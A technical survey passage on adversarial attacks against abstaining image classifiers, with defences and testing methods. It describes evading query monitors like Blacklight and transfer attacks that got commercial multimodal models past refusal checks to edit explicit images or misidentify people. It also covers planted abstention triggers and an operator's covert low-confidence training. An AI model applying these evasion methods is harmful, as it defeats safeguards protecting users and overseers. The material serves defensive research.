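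Changes to discarded pixels account almost exactly for the nearest-neighbour result. Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side keeps about 5% of its pixels, but an attacker who doesn't know this spreads the perturbation over all of them. To have the same effect on the pixels that are kept, the perturbation's L2 length must be 1,024/224, or about 4.6, times as large. The measured increase, from 3.6 to 16.5, is also about 4.6 times.

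An attacker who knows the scaling method can avoid this waste by shrinking the image first and running the whole attack at 224 pixels. The system accepts images of any size and leaves one of the right size alone, so every change reaches the network. The attacker then has to find the full-size image closest to the original that shrinks to the finished adversarial one. Scaling is a linear operation, so it can be written as a matrix M, and the answer is

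$$\hat{x} = x + M^{+}(\hat{x}_m - x_m)$$

where x_m and x̂_m are the small images before and after the attack and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which gives the shortest change with the required effect. For nearest-neighbour scaling, this means writing the changes into the surviving pixels and leaving the rest alone.

Rounding and JPEG compression need a different method of attack because their output can take only certain values. The attacker applies the preprocessing to each query before sending it, so that the search uses only directions that the preprocessing doesn't remove.

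With 4-bit rounding or JPEG, the informed attacker needed a smaller change than with no preprocessing, probably because rounding magnifies some small changes. These defences may therefore help an attacker who knows about them, although they slow down one who doesn't.

Finding out which preprocessing a system uses takes few queries. Sitawarin and colleagues first use about 40 queries to find a pair of images that differ by one level in one pixel but get different labels. Both images lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change is likely to give them the same label.

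The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step, such as bilinear shrinking to 224 pixels, and alters both images in ways that this step would remove completely. If the guess is right, the network receives the same inputs as before, so the labels stay the same. If it is wrong, the alterations reach the network and will probably change at least one label. Repeating the test with new alterations makes a wrong guess unlikely to pass.

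On models hosted by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, identifying the preprocessing took an average of 49 queries for commonly used scaling settings, 52 for cropping and 70 for JPEG quality. Searching every possible size from 200 to 800 pixels took 632. An attacker only has to do this once and can then use the result for every image. Attacks made without this information stopped improving after about 10,000 queries and never matched those that used it.

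The same approach weakens defences against image-scaling attacks. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes a label-only attack on the scaling step and the classifier together, and reports that most existing scaling defences do not work against it. A defence that stops an attacker from hiding a whole second picture may still let through a smaller change that makes the network misclassify the image.

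Adding random noise to each query makes the answers less informative. Near the decision boundary, the noise can change the label, so the attacker can't tell whether a small step helped. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that the protection depends on how large the defender's noise is relative to the attacker's exploratory steps. An attacker can therefore reduce the protection by taking larger steps, though this makes the estimate less precise. Averaging the scores from 100 repeats of each query also cuts the effect of independent noise to a tenth, but requires 100 times as many queries.

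### Watching for similar queries

Thousands of nearly identical images sent to a system are good reason to suspect an attack, even if each image looks harmless. Early monitoring defences compared the queries from each account and banned accounts that looked suspicious. Li and colleagues showed that this achieves little against an attacker with many accounts. In one attack of 328 queries, the defence banned an account after about 50 queries and the attacker moved to another, so the system still answered 322 of them.

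Blacklight compares each new query with earlier ones from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values using a secret random element, turns parts of the result into short codes with a one-way function and keeps a selection of the codes as the image's fingerprint. Similar images share many codes. If a new fingerprint overlaps with any stored one by more than a threshold, the system rejects the query. Rejection here is a form of abstention that depends on earlier queries, so a single image can't trigger it.

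Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight query attacks. It detected seven of them within two to nine queries and the Boundary Attack within 50 on average, and none succeeded when Blacklight rejected every query it detected. Blacklight has to clear its stored fingerprints periodically, perhaps every day or two, so a patient attacker could try to avoid detection by waiting for them to be cleared between queries. But at one query per day, 5,000 queries would take almost 14 years.

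These results did not hold against attackers who studied the defence. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues used rejected queries to guide their attack. It first sends queries to learn how different two images must be to avoid a match. It then chooses steps just large enough to pass and draws a new step whenever the system rejects a query. This raised the success of common attacks on Blacklight and similar defences from almost 0% to almost 100%.

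Monitoring also can't detect a transfer attack, because the attacker doesn't need to send the target a series of queries. For this reason, Li and colleagues suggest combining Blacklight with adversarial training.

### Transfer attacks on commercial AI models

Transfer has become more useful to attackers since companies began selling models that read both images and text. Public image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers that describe its content, seem to respond to perturbations much as the encoders inside commercial products do. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested this on six commercial models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2.

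They ran ordinary PGD on several public versions of CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and their captions. The attack changed each picture, mostly within 8/255, to move its encoding towards that of another picture or a phrase. They had no access to the commercial models' weights and deliberately used no new attack technique.

| Aim | Altered images | Success rate, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Make a model call a real historical photograph fake | 8, each tried five times | 37.5% to 100% |
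| Make a model name a chosen wrong person | 90 | 22.2% to 54.4% |
| Stop a model from naming the right person | 90 | 84.4% to 95.6% |
| Get an image generator to edit an explicit picture | 100 | 82% to 94% |
| Get an image generator to depict a public figure | 100 | 86% |

The last two rows are failures of abstention, which can occur whenever refusal depends on recognising the content and recognition fails. The image generators had refused all the unaltered pictures, as intended. After the attack, the part of the system that decides whether to refuse apparently classified the content as a toy or an unknown face, while the generator still reproduced what was visible in the picture. Two commercial detectors of explicit images also classified all the altered pictures as neutral.

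A refusal that covers a whole category of question is harder to attack, because it does not depend on what the model recognises. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 decline to identify people from photographs, so Zhang and colleagues left them out of the identity tests. But when the altered picture was a screenshot of a news article with a name in its headline, both models gave the attacker's chosen name every time.

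Checking with a second system may not help if that system looks at the same altered picture. For example, an altered photograph of one public figure made Google's reverse image search return results about another. A fallback that sends a rejected image to a second classifier or gives the model access to web search may fail for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues selected the original pictures and targets by hand, and some of the perturbations were visible at high resolution. Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack, probably because the models could still read the words. Changing how a model read a medicine box required a perturbation budget of 32/255, which made an acne drug that causes birth defects pass as safe in pregnancy on five of the six models.

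A real attacker could do better than these rates by testing several versions in private and publishing only one that works. Even if a defence stopped 95% of independent attempts, about 64% of attackers who tried 20 times would succeed at least once.

### Why laboratory attacks can fail on the road

An attack that fools a single model may fail against a product that combines many observations. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercially sold cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of one system, but few carried over to others, and overall success rates were much lower than laboratory tests had suggested.

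They identify memory as a likely major cause. Once one of these systems has recognised a sign, it keeps the result until the car has passed the sign's position. An attack that hides a stop sign must therefore work in every frame as the car approaches. If the attack worked in 95% of frames, and the frames were independent, the sign would stay hidden through 50 frames only 8% of the time. Real frames resemble each other, so the true figure would be higher.

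Memory has the opposite effect on attacks that make a false sign appear, because a single misreading can persist. A designer has to decide which error is more dangerous before relying on memory. These results don't show that the underlying classifiers are robust, since an attacker who knows about the memory can design an attack that accounts for it.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

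Limited access, monitoring and memory all make attacks harder, but attackers can learn about or get round each of them. Researchers therefore mostly test a design against an attacker who knows everything about it. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined whether those tests were good enough by attacking thirteen defences from three leading conferences. It circumvented all thirteen, and most were no more robust than an undefended model or the baseline they built on.

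The attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without adapting the attack to their own defence. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

Two of the thirteen, Yin's and Roth's, were detectors that also appear in Tramèr's later comparison of detectors with classifiers. The claim for Yin's looked too good to be true. The claim for Roth's was modest enough to pass Tramèr's check, but it was also wrong.

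A recurring mistake was to optimise a loss that did not correspond to a successful attack. Ordinary PGD has this problem on a system with a confidence threshold, because its loss does not account for whether the system accepts the wrong label. The attack paper calls such losses inconsistent. A tester can check for this without running anything, by asking whether the image with the best possible loss would always count as a successful attack.

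Matching features avoids the problem for many detectors. The attacker picks a clean image x* from another class and looks for a permitted change to x that gives it the same features h at some inner layer:

$$\min_{\|\hat{x}-x\|\le\varepsilon}\;\|h(\hat{x})-h(x^*)\|$$

If the match is close enough, everything the system computes from those features is nearly the same as for x*, including the label, the confidence and any detector score, so the attacker doesn't need a separate term for each. A system that accepts x* will usually accept the attacked image too.

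The k-Winners-Take-All defence was also built to make gradients useless. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, outputs of (5.0, 4.9) become (5.0, 0), but raising the second by 0.2 gives (0, 5.1), so a tiny change to the picture can make the network's output jump. The attack paper recommends trying a different search method when gradients are this unreliable. Query attacks can work well here, even though the tester has the weights, because they measure how the output changes over a small region rather than relying on the slope at a single point.

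Several designers also claimed that combining their defence with adversarial training was stronger than either method alone. Many of these combinations were weaker than adversarial training alone because, as with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training was too weak.

### A testing procedure

No fixed sequence of attacks would have beaten all thirteen defences, and the attack paper concludes that adaptive attacks can't be automated. But its methods, and the failures described in earlier sections, suggest an order of work for a fail-safe classifier:

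1. Define success as a wrong label that the system accepts, and attack the whole system at once, including the preprocessing, every member and the abstention score. Start with the simplest loss that fits this definition, and try each wrong label separately.
2. If the attack stalls, find the part that masks the gradient. Replace it with something smoother or remove it, attack the simplified copy, and submit the resulting images to the real system. The attack on CrossMax worked this way.
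3. If the system is random, average over many draws at each step. Classify each finished image several times with new draws, and record both the average result and whether any attempt succeeded.
4. Run the same attack on a version of the system that is certain to have adversarial examples within the budget.
5. Save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

Step 4 tests the attack itself. If the attack fails on a system where success is always possible, its failure on the real system is only weak evidence that the real system is robust. The original attack on Ensemble everything everywhere failed this test. Passing does not prove that an attack is strong enough, since the planted examples may be easier to find than real ones.

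Step 5 catches errors that make an attack look stronger than it is. For every image, the program should confirm that no colour value differs from the original by more than ε and that all values lie in the permitted range. This check would have caught the coding error that let an earlier attack on the same defence exceed its perturbation limit. The images should also go through the real system again after saving, because an ordinary image file rounds each colour value to a whole number, which can undo a delicate perturbation.

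Fixed collections of attacks are still useful as a first test. Scionis and colleagues combine attacks that search for the smallest successful change, and keep the best result for each image. One run gives robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest changes found for four images have lengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 0.3 and 50% at 0.5. For L2 changes, a combination limited to 4,000 passes through the model matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566 passes, on 12 of 13 defences. For L∞ changes, their combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10 of 13.

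The same method would suit a fail-safe classifier if the attacks searched for the smallest change that makes the classifier accept a wrong label. It can still miss a weakness that none of the attacks in the collection exploits, so a flat or slowly falling curve may reflect masked gradients rather than robustness.

### What a fail-safe design should report

Robust accuracy alone says too little about a system that can abstain. A reader needs enough figures to work out how often an attack succeeds, how far to trust an answer and how much ordinary use suffers:

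| Figure | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, and the false rejection rate at the threshold actually used | The system may look safe because it rejects many ordinary images |
| Shares of attacked images that are correct, rejected and wrong | Robust accuracy with rejection can hide a high error rate among the answers |
| Results over a range of budgets and under more than one norm | The design may fail just outside the budget chosen for the test |
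| Results for transfer, label-only and white-box attackers, with the number of queries | A weak attack with full access can hide a weakness that a black-box attack finds |
| For a random system, the result of repeated attempts | An average hides how soon a persistent attacker succeeds |
| Attack steps, restarts and success on the deliberately breakable version | A failed attack may only show that the attack was poor |
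| Smallest change that forces an abstention | An attacker may be able to disable the system without ever fooling it |

The code and the attacked images matter as much as the figures, because other researchers can use them to find mistakes that make the figures too high or too low. All thirteen defences could be re-examined thoroughly because their code was public or available on request.

### Can AI agents do the testing?

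A good adaptive attack can take an expert weeks, and far more defences appear than experts can examine. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do this work. Each agent is given a defence's code and has to produce images that defeat it.

An earlier version, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes how they built the test. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code, but could run the code from only 46 papers, which gave 51 working implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. These use similar ideas, in code written to be easy to follow.

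The agent has to alter 1,000 images, with perturbations of at most 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half the clean figure, so a defence with 90% clean accuracy counts as broken below 45%. The leading RobustBench model keeps well over half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would be very hard to break by this standard. A perfect score may be impossible if the collection includes networks that robust.

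| Agent | Real research code | Simplified code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The gap between the two columns suggests that the agents knew the attack techniques but had trouble applying them to untidy code. The earlier version supports this with a breakdown for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had to complete four steps in order. It lost the most defences at the first step, where it got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form. It then made 22 of those differentiable, carried out a useful single-step attack on 13 and a successful PGD attack on 11.

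In that version, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that the release did not contain. When a defence masked its gradients, the agents could follow a misleading gradient without working out what was wrong. Giving the agents the published attack on a defence did not help much. The cost was low, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

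These scores come from models released by mid-2025. In March 2026 the newest model in the benchmark's public table of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, was still Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tested agents lost most of their attempts when working with large, untidy code. AI models have since become much better at this, so 37% probably understates what current agents can do. A designer can already use such an agent as a cheap first attacker. If the agent breaks the defence, the designer can easily verify the result by classifying the images again, but a failed attack reveals little about whether an expert would succeed.

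## Attacks that make the system abstain

Robust accuracy with rejection counts a rejected attack as a success for the defence. This suits cases where the attacker gains nothing from a rejection. For example, someone who alters a photograph to unlock another person's phone fails if the phone requires a passcode instead.

Counting every abstention as a successful defence is wrong when the refusal itself does harm. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects an altered "speed limit 60" sign and then needs a person to adjust the speed. A car that stops in traffic because of a sticker endangers the cars behind it. An upload filter that blocks whatever it can't classify can keep legitimate pictures offline, and a reviewer with thousands of alerts may miss the one that matters. Chen and colleagues' penalty for rejecting small perturbations addresses part of this problem,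 but a designer also needs to know how easily an attacker can cause an abstention and what happens afterwards.

### Why a smaller change is enough

If the confidence threshold is above 0.5 and the scores change continuously with the input, any perturbation that turns an accepted correct answer into an accepted wrong one can be scaled down to one that forces an abstention. As the perturbation grows from zero to full size, the probability of the correct class goes from above one half to below it, so at some point it is exactly one half. No other class can exceed one half at that point, so the system abstains.

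Forcing an abstention can take a much smaller perturbation than getting a wrong answer accepted. The clean cat picture from the section on confidence had logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog, with a threshold of 0.9. If an attack lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit by equal amounts, the system abstains once each has moved by 0.28, but it accepts "dog" only after each has moved by 2.73. If the logits move in proportion to the perturbation, forcing an abstention takes about a tenth of the perturbation needed to get "dog" accepted.

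An attacker can also force an abstention when an ensemble answers only if enough members agree. If all N members agree on a clean image and the rule requires k votes, the attacker has to change only N − k + 1 labels to block the answer, but must change k labels to the same wrong class to cause a wrong answer. With five members and a unanimity rule, forcing an abstention takes one changed label and causing a wrong answer takes five. Stricter rules therefore make wrong answers harder to cause and abstentions easier. Masking defences that raise an alert have the same trade-off.

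### Corrupting confidence without changing the label

ACE, the attack that Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) introduced in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, spoils the confidence scores and leaves every label alone. With κ as the confidence score, it takes one step:

$$\tilde{x} = x \mp \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x\kappa(x)$$

The sign is minus if the classifier's label is right, which lowers its confidence, and plus if the label is wrong. If the step changes the label, ACE halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times.

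The table gives results on ImageNet for an attacker who computed gradients on substitute networks. The figures are AURC, the error rate among the answers, averaged over all coverage levels. Budgets are on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Classifier | Accuracy | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 7.0% | 14.2% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
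| Five ResNet50 networks, different substitutes | 77.6% | 6.4% | 7.5% | 18.2% | 29.1% |
| Five ResNet50 networks, matching substitutes | 77.6% | 6.4% | 8.3% | 27.9% | 38.1% |

Ranking images at random would give an AURC equal to the error rate, about 24% for ResNet50. At ε = 0.005, ResNet50's confidence therefore ranked images much worse than chance. That budget is 1.3 colour levels out of 255. The smallest budget is an eighth of a level, which an ordinary image file would round away, so the figures in that column matter only if the attacker can submit unrounded values.

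The attack also worked on SelectiveNet, which learns its own rejection score. On CIFAR-10, one version accepted 64.8% of images and mislabelled 0.12% of those. Under a white-box attack at ε = 0.005, the error rate at the same coverage rose to 7.96%. The network mislabelled 5.17% of all images, so the error rate at this coverage could not exceed 7.98%. The attack had moved nearly all the mislabelled images into the accepted group, displacing correctly labelled ones.

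ACE needs the correct labels. An attacker who only wants abstentions doesn't need them, because lowering confidence on every image is enough. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues tested this kind of attack on 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024). This attack pushed the class probabilities towards equality, and a second pushed them towards the label already predicted. The gap between the resulting entropies measures how much an attacker can change the score.

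On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 out of a possible 2.30, excluding one network whose masked gradients made the result unreliable. On ImageNet at 4/255, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 out of a possible 6.91. Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also protects uncertainty scores, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv had found no significant protection from it against ACE.

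These results conflict less than they seem to, because a modest change in entropy can still reverse a decision. If all the probability lies on two classes, raising the entropy by 0.2 lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.78. Ledda and colleagues also argue that robust networks resist attacks partly because they are less confident to begin with. That helps little if the designer sets the threshold using clean images, because the threshold then falls too.

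The opposite attack, which raises confidence, can get unfamiliar pictures past the threshold. Ledda and colleagues showed CIFAR-10 networks pictures of objects from classes absent from their training data. Under attack, the chance that such a picture had higher entropy than a familiar one fell from 84% to 67% for one network and from 84% to 35% for another, so the second network was usually less uncertain about the unfamiliar picture.

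### Planting the abstention during training

An attacker who can alter the training data can plant a trigger that makes the system abstain. Lorenz and colleagues tested this on classifiers that answer only when they can certify the prediction. They added a small white square to some training pictures and gave those pictures random labels, so the network never learned a stable answer for pictures with the square. At run time, the attacker adds the square to any picture they want the system to reject.

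On German traffic signs, poisoned pictures equal to 1% of the training set cut the certified share of signs with the square from 83.0% to 40.8%, with training designed for certification and a budget of 0.005. The certified share of signs without the square fell only from 83.2% to 82.2%, so a test on clean images would be unlikely to reveal the problem. An attacker who controlled the whole training process had a larger effect, cutting the certified share of digits with the square from about 95% to zero at a budget of 0.05, while 98.6% of the labels remained correct.

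Three existing defences against planted triggers did little. Two found nothing because they look for triggers that push images towards a particular wrong class. The third removed inactive parts of the network and restored some of the lost certificates but far from all.

### How many abstentions are attacks

Even without forced abstentions, attacks can be a tiny share of what reaches the fallback. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 clean images and 100 attacks a day, rejects 5% of the clean images and catches 43 of the attacks. These rates are close to those of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier on CIFAR-10. The fallback then receives 50,000 clean images and 43 attacks, or 50,043 inputs, and the chance that any one of them is an attack is

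$$\Pr(\text{attack}\mid\text{abstain}) = \frac{100\times 0.43}{100\times 0.43 + 1{,}000{,}000\times 0.05} \approx 0.00086$$

About 1 in 1,164 images sent for review is an attack. At ten seconds per image, reviewing them all takes 139 hours a day, and a reviewer sees an attack about once every three and a quarter hours of work. The other 57 attacks never reach a reviewer.

Catching more attacks barely changes the share of rejected inputs that are attacks. Even if the system caught all 100, the share would be only 1 in 501. Lowering the false rejection rate to 0.1% while still catching 43 attacks would raise it to 1 in 24, but a threshold that rejects fewer clean images normally catches fewer attacks too.

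Reviewing rejected images is still useful if it also corrects ordinary mistakes. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 example, the network would have mislabelled about a quarter of the images it rejected. But at these rates an abstention is almost no evidence of an attack, and a reviewer who expects manipulation will nearly always find an ordinary picture.

Forced abstentions add to this queue. If the review team can handle 60,000 images a day, an attacker needs to add only about 10,000, or 1% of the day's traffic, to exceed its capacity. The attacker can then submit a harmful image and hope it waits in the queue or gets through a hurried check.

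### What the fallback must withstand

Lorenz and colleagues divide fallbacks into those that give a worse answer and those that take more time or money. For the second kind, with a as the share of inputs on which the system abstains, the average cost per input is

$$c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$$

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes roughly a thousand times as long as a network to classify a picture. If the network takes 1 unit of time and the person takes 1,000, the average time per picture is 51 units at an abstention rate of 5% and 901 at 90%. A fallback sized for the abstention rate in clean tests will fail under attack, so they recommend one that can handle the system's full load.

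In one example, an app store scans submissions for malicious software and sends uncertain ones to human reviewers. An attacker hides a trigger in a code library that many apps use. The scanner then abstains on all of those apps, and the reviewers can't keep up, which delays harmless updates as well.

A designer might respond by abstaining less when reviewers are busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which language models defer questions to human experts with limited capacity and the penalty for deferring depends on how busy the experts are. Under Chow's rule, a higher penalty for abstaining lowers the confidence threshold. If congestion raises the penalty from 0.1 to 0.4, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.6. An attacker could therefore flood the queue first, then submit an input whose wrong label needs a confidence of only 0.6 to be accepted.

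The fallback also has to be independent of whatever the attacker has altered, so a second classifier given the same image is unsuitable. A radar sensor or a stored map doesn't depend on the camera's pixels, though a map can be out of date. If the system chooses among several fallbacks, an attacker can also target that choice. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attacks that alter an input so that it goes to a less accurate expert, or to an associate of the attacker who is paid for each case.

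The fallback must also be safe in the situation where the system abstains. Lorenz and colleagues describe a sticker on a road sign that makes every passing car hand control to its driver. This is tolerable if the driver is awake and has time to react. SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, calls the intended end state of a fallback a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

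### Blocking or letting through

When no good fallback is available, the system has to block the input or let it through. Safety engineers usually choose the error that does less harm. Railway track circuits are designed to show the line as occupied and hold trains at a red signal when they lose current, because a needless delay is less harmful than a collision. Many electrically locked exit doors unlock when the power fails, because trapping people in a fire is worse than admitting an intruder.

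We can use the base rates to apply this roughly to images. Let H be the harm from letting one attack through and B the harm from blocking one legitimate image. Blocking all 50,043 inputs prevents 43H of harm but causes 50,000B, so it is worthwhile only if H is more than about 1,163 times B. The ratio of H to B might be lower than that for a holiday photo filter, but probably not for an airport weapons scanner.

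This calculation treats the number of attacks as fixed, but attackers can adapt to the rule. If a system accepts images when the classifier is uncertain, an attacker doesn't need to produce a confident wrong label. A much smaller change that makes the classifier abstain is enough to get a harmful image accepted. Accepting uncertain images is therefore a poor default wherever people have a reason to evade the filter.

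Blocking is safer when the person who alters the image is also the one harmed by the rejection. An uploader who makes a filter reject their own picture has mostly harmed themselves, but a person who puts a sticker on a road sign affects every passing driver. In such cases, a partial response may be better than blocking fully or not at all. For example, the car could slow down and rely on other sensors until it has passed the sign.

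### Refusals that the operator arranges

The operator of a system can also misuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to give low-confidence predictions for those applicants, then sends them through a slow review that many will abandon.

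Their training method, Mirage, lowers confidence on a chosen group while keeping the correct label on top. For C classes and a correct label y, it trains the network towards

$$t(c) = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C} + \varepsilon\,\mathbf{1}\{c=y\}$$

Here ε is a setting between 0 and 1, not a perturbation budget. In one test, a network sorted photographs of faces into 12 age groups, and Mirage targeted white men with ε = 0.15. The target probability was 0.22 for the correct group and 0.07 for each of the others, and most thresholds would reject a prediction with a confidence of 0.22. Overall accuracy was 56.91% before the attack and 56.98% after, so an audit of accuracy would not detect it.

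Calibration does reveal the change, because the model is right about the targeted people far more often than its confidence implies. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 6.7 to 17.3 percentage points. To check this without seeing the model, Rabanser and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it:

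1. The operator commits to one model, so it can't swap in another for the audit.
2. The auditor supplies labelled reference images, and the operator proves that the reported confidences come from that model.
3. The protocol groups the images by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each group.
4. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below a public limit.

The reference images must include enough of the targeted people, or the gap won't show. The check is also slow for image models. Each face takes an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication, so a reference set of 1,000 faces would take almost four days if processed one at a time.

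A failed check doesn't prove dishonesty, since a model can be badly calibrated by accident. Adversarially trained networks are especially likely to fail. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Ledda and colleagues tested was underconfident by an average of 27 points on clean images, a larger gap than Mirage produced on the faces. An honest operator would have to recalibrate such a network before the audit.

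### When abstaining on an injected input is free

A branch of learning theory studies how well any learner can do when an attacker inserts inputs into a stream of genuine ones. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) penalizes the learner for every wrong answer and for every abstention on a genuine input, but not for abstaining on an injected one. The learner sees the correct label after each round but never finds out which inputs were genuine.

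How fast charged errors accumulate depends on whether the learner knows the distribution of genuine inputs. If it does, earlier work shows that the total over T rounds need grow no faster than d² log T, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of rules can label in every possible way. If it doesn't, Edelman and Goel prove that the total can grow as fast as √T even when d is 1. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, ignoring constant factors.

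In the proof, an attacker splits the T rounds into about √T similar blocks and makes only one of them, chosen at random, genuine. An abstention therefore has about a 1/√T chance of being penalized. Within each block, roughly one input in √T has a positive label, and the learner can't predict which before it appears, so always answering "negative" is wrong about as often as an abstention is penalized. Either way, the learner loses about 1/√T per round, or about √T over all T rounds.

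Abstention still makes some problems learnable that otherwise wouldn't be. Earlier work had shown that attackers who add correctly labelled training examples can defeat any learner that always answers, even for rules that simply divide a plane with a straight line. For these rules, Edelman and Goel give a method that can abstain and whose total error over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), or 10,000 in a million rounds before constant and logarithmic factors. But these bounds don't count abstentions on injected inputs, so they don't rule out an attacker filling the review queue with such inputs.
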